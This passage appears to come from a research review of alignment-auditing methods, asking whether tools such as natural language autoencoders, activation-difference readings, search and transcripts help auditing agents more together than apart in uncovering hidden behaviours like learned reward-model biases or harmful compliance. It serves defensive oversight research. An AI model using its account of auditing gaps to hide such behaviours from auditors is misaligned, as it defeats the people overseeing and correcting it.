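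The two tools could plausibly help each other. Agents with all the data tended to assume that the problem came from the later stages of training and searched mainly there, so they did worse than agents that had only the pretraining text. A description that mentions reward-model biases could lead the agent back to the right documents. The agent could equally have won using the NLA's description without ever finding the documents. Logs of the winning runs could distinguish these cases, because in the first the agent must have searched using the description's terms after receiving it.

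Even if the handoff is real, a simple instruction or hint might replace it. An auditor could tell the agent to search the pretraining text first, or tell a search-only agent in one sentence that the target seems to have learned about reward-model biases. If either worked as well as access to the NLA, the tool's benefit would just be a better choice of where to search.

Two choices probably made the NLA look better than it would in an ordinary audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it at a layer where earlier research had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, so an auditor who didn't know the answer might have picked the wrong layer. The researchers also added a clause to the 2025 scoring rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model. This corrected a gap in the rules but made the new win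 rates not comparable with the old ones.

The choice of layer may matter less for newer NLAs. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training changes that let an NLA use activations from several layers and token positions and produce fewer false claims. An improved NLA could succeed more often on its own, which would also raise the pooled result that joint use has to beat.

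### Bundled tools and single aids

Some experiments give the agent several kinds of evidence at once. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They gave their agent readings of the difference and text the model wrote while they steered it along that difference. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than prompting baselines.

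Comparing the whole bundle with prompting shows that the bundle is useful, but not how its parts relate. The readings might have told the agent what to look for in the steered text, or either part alone might have been enough. The second is a serious possibility because both parts come from the same activation differences. If fine-tuning on cake recipes leaves a trace of baking, for example, the readings may list baking words while the steered model writes about cakes. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to run the agent once with only the readings and once with only the steered text, then compare the merged answers from those two runs with the answers of an agent that had both.

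The result may also depend on how the targets were made. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable portion of a model's representations, and that behaviours that emerge more diffusely may be harder to find. On models with such behaviours, the two parts might fail on different cases, which would make them worth combining, or both might fail.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) compares auditing with no aid to auditing with aids that don't read activations: a real codebase and transcripts. When Grok audited DeepSeek for harmful compliance, transcripts multiplied the odds of eliciting the behaviour by about 3.3 (95% interval 1.05 to 10.2), while the codebase made no clear difference. When Grok audited another Grok model for the same behaviour, the codebase cut the odds to 0.29 times the no-aid level (interval 0.09 to 0.88).

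With about 20 comparisons of this kind, we would expect one result below the usual 5% threshold by chance, so neither figure is strong evidence alone. But if the codebase does help some auditors and hinder others, a pair of aids that works well for one auditor may not work for another. A joint test would start with the same comparison with no aid and add an auditor that has both the codebase and the transcripts.

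### The conditions still missing

None of these audits compares using two tools together with using each separately and merging the results, at equal effort. Audits that make this comparison may exist, especially among the newest papers. The CHIVE study, in which Anthropic found no gain from activation-reading tools, also gave its agents those tools one at a time.

Running the missing test on AuditBench would take relatively little compute. The benchmark's 12 added tools form 66 pairs, and the success rates for each target are enough to estimate every pair's union baseline without another run. Testing all 66 pairs jointly at the benchmark's usual scale would take about 59,000 runs, but testing one pair would take 896, plus longer runs with each single tool to equalize effort. A good pair to test would have a low union baseline on targets where at least one tool passes the strong-evidence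 test, because useful output is going unused on those targets.

| Study | Conditions | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues, agent runs | Chat alone, and chat with each of 12 tools | What each tool adds to chat, and where it interferes; no test of two added tools |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, single-turn tests | Tool output without an investigator | Roughly what a tool reveals without follow-up; too different from the agent runs to establish synergy |
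| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, tool removal | Different sets of chat, search and interpretability tools | The agent seems to need search or interpretability tools; substitution is plausible but not established |
| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, outer agent | Single runs, and an outer agent that reads many reports | Combining repeated attempts helps; nothing about pairs of tools |
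| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Search and the NLA, separately and together, on one target | The NLA adds to search in one setting and not in another; synergy would require a comparison with the pooled results at equal effort |
| Minder and colleagues | A bundle of readings and steered text, against prompting | The bundle helps; not which part, or whether the parts help each other |
| *Audit tools of the trade* | A codebase or transcripts, each against no aid | The effect of each aid for a given auditor and target; nothing about the two together |
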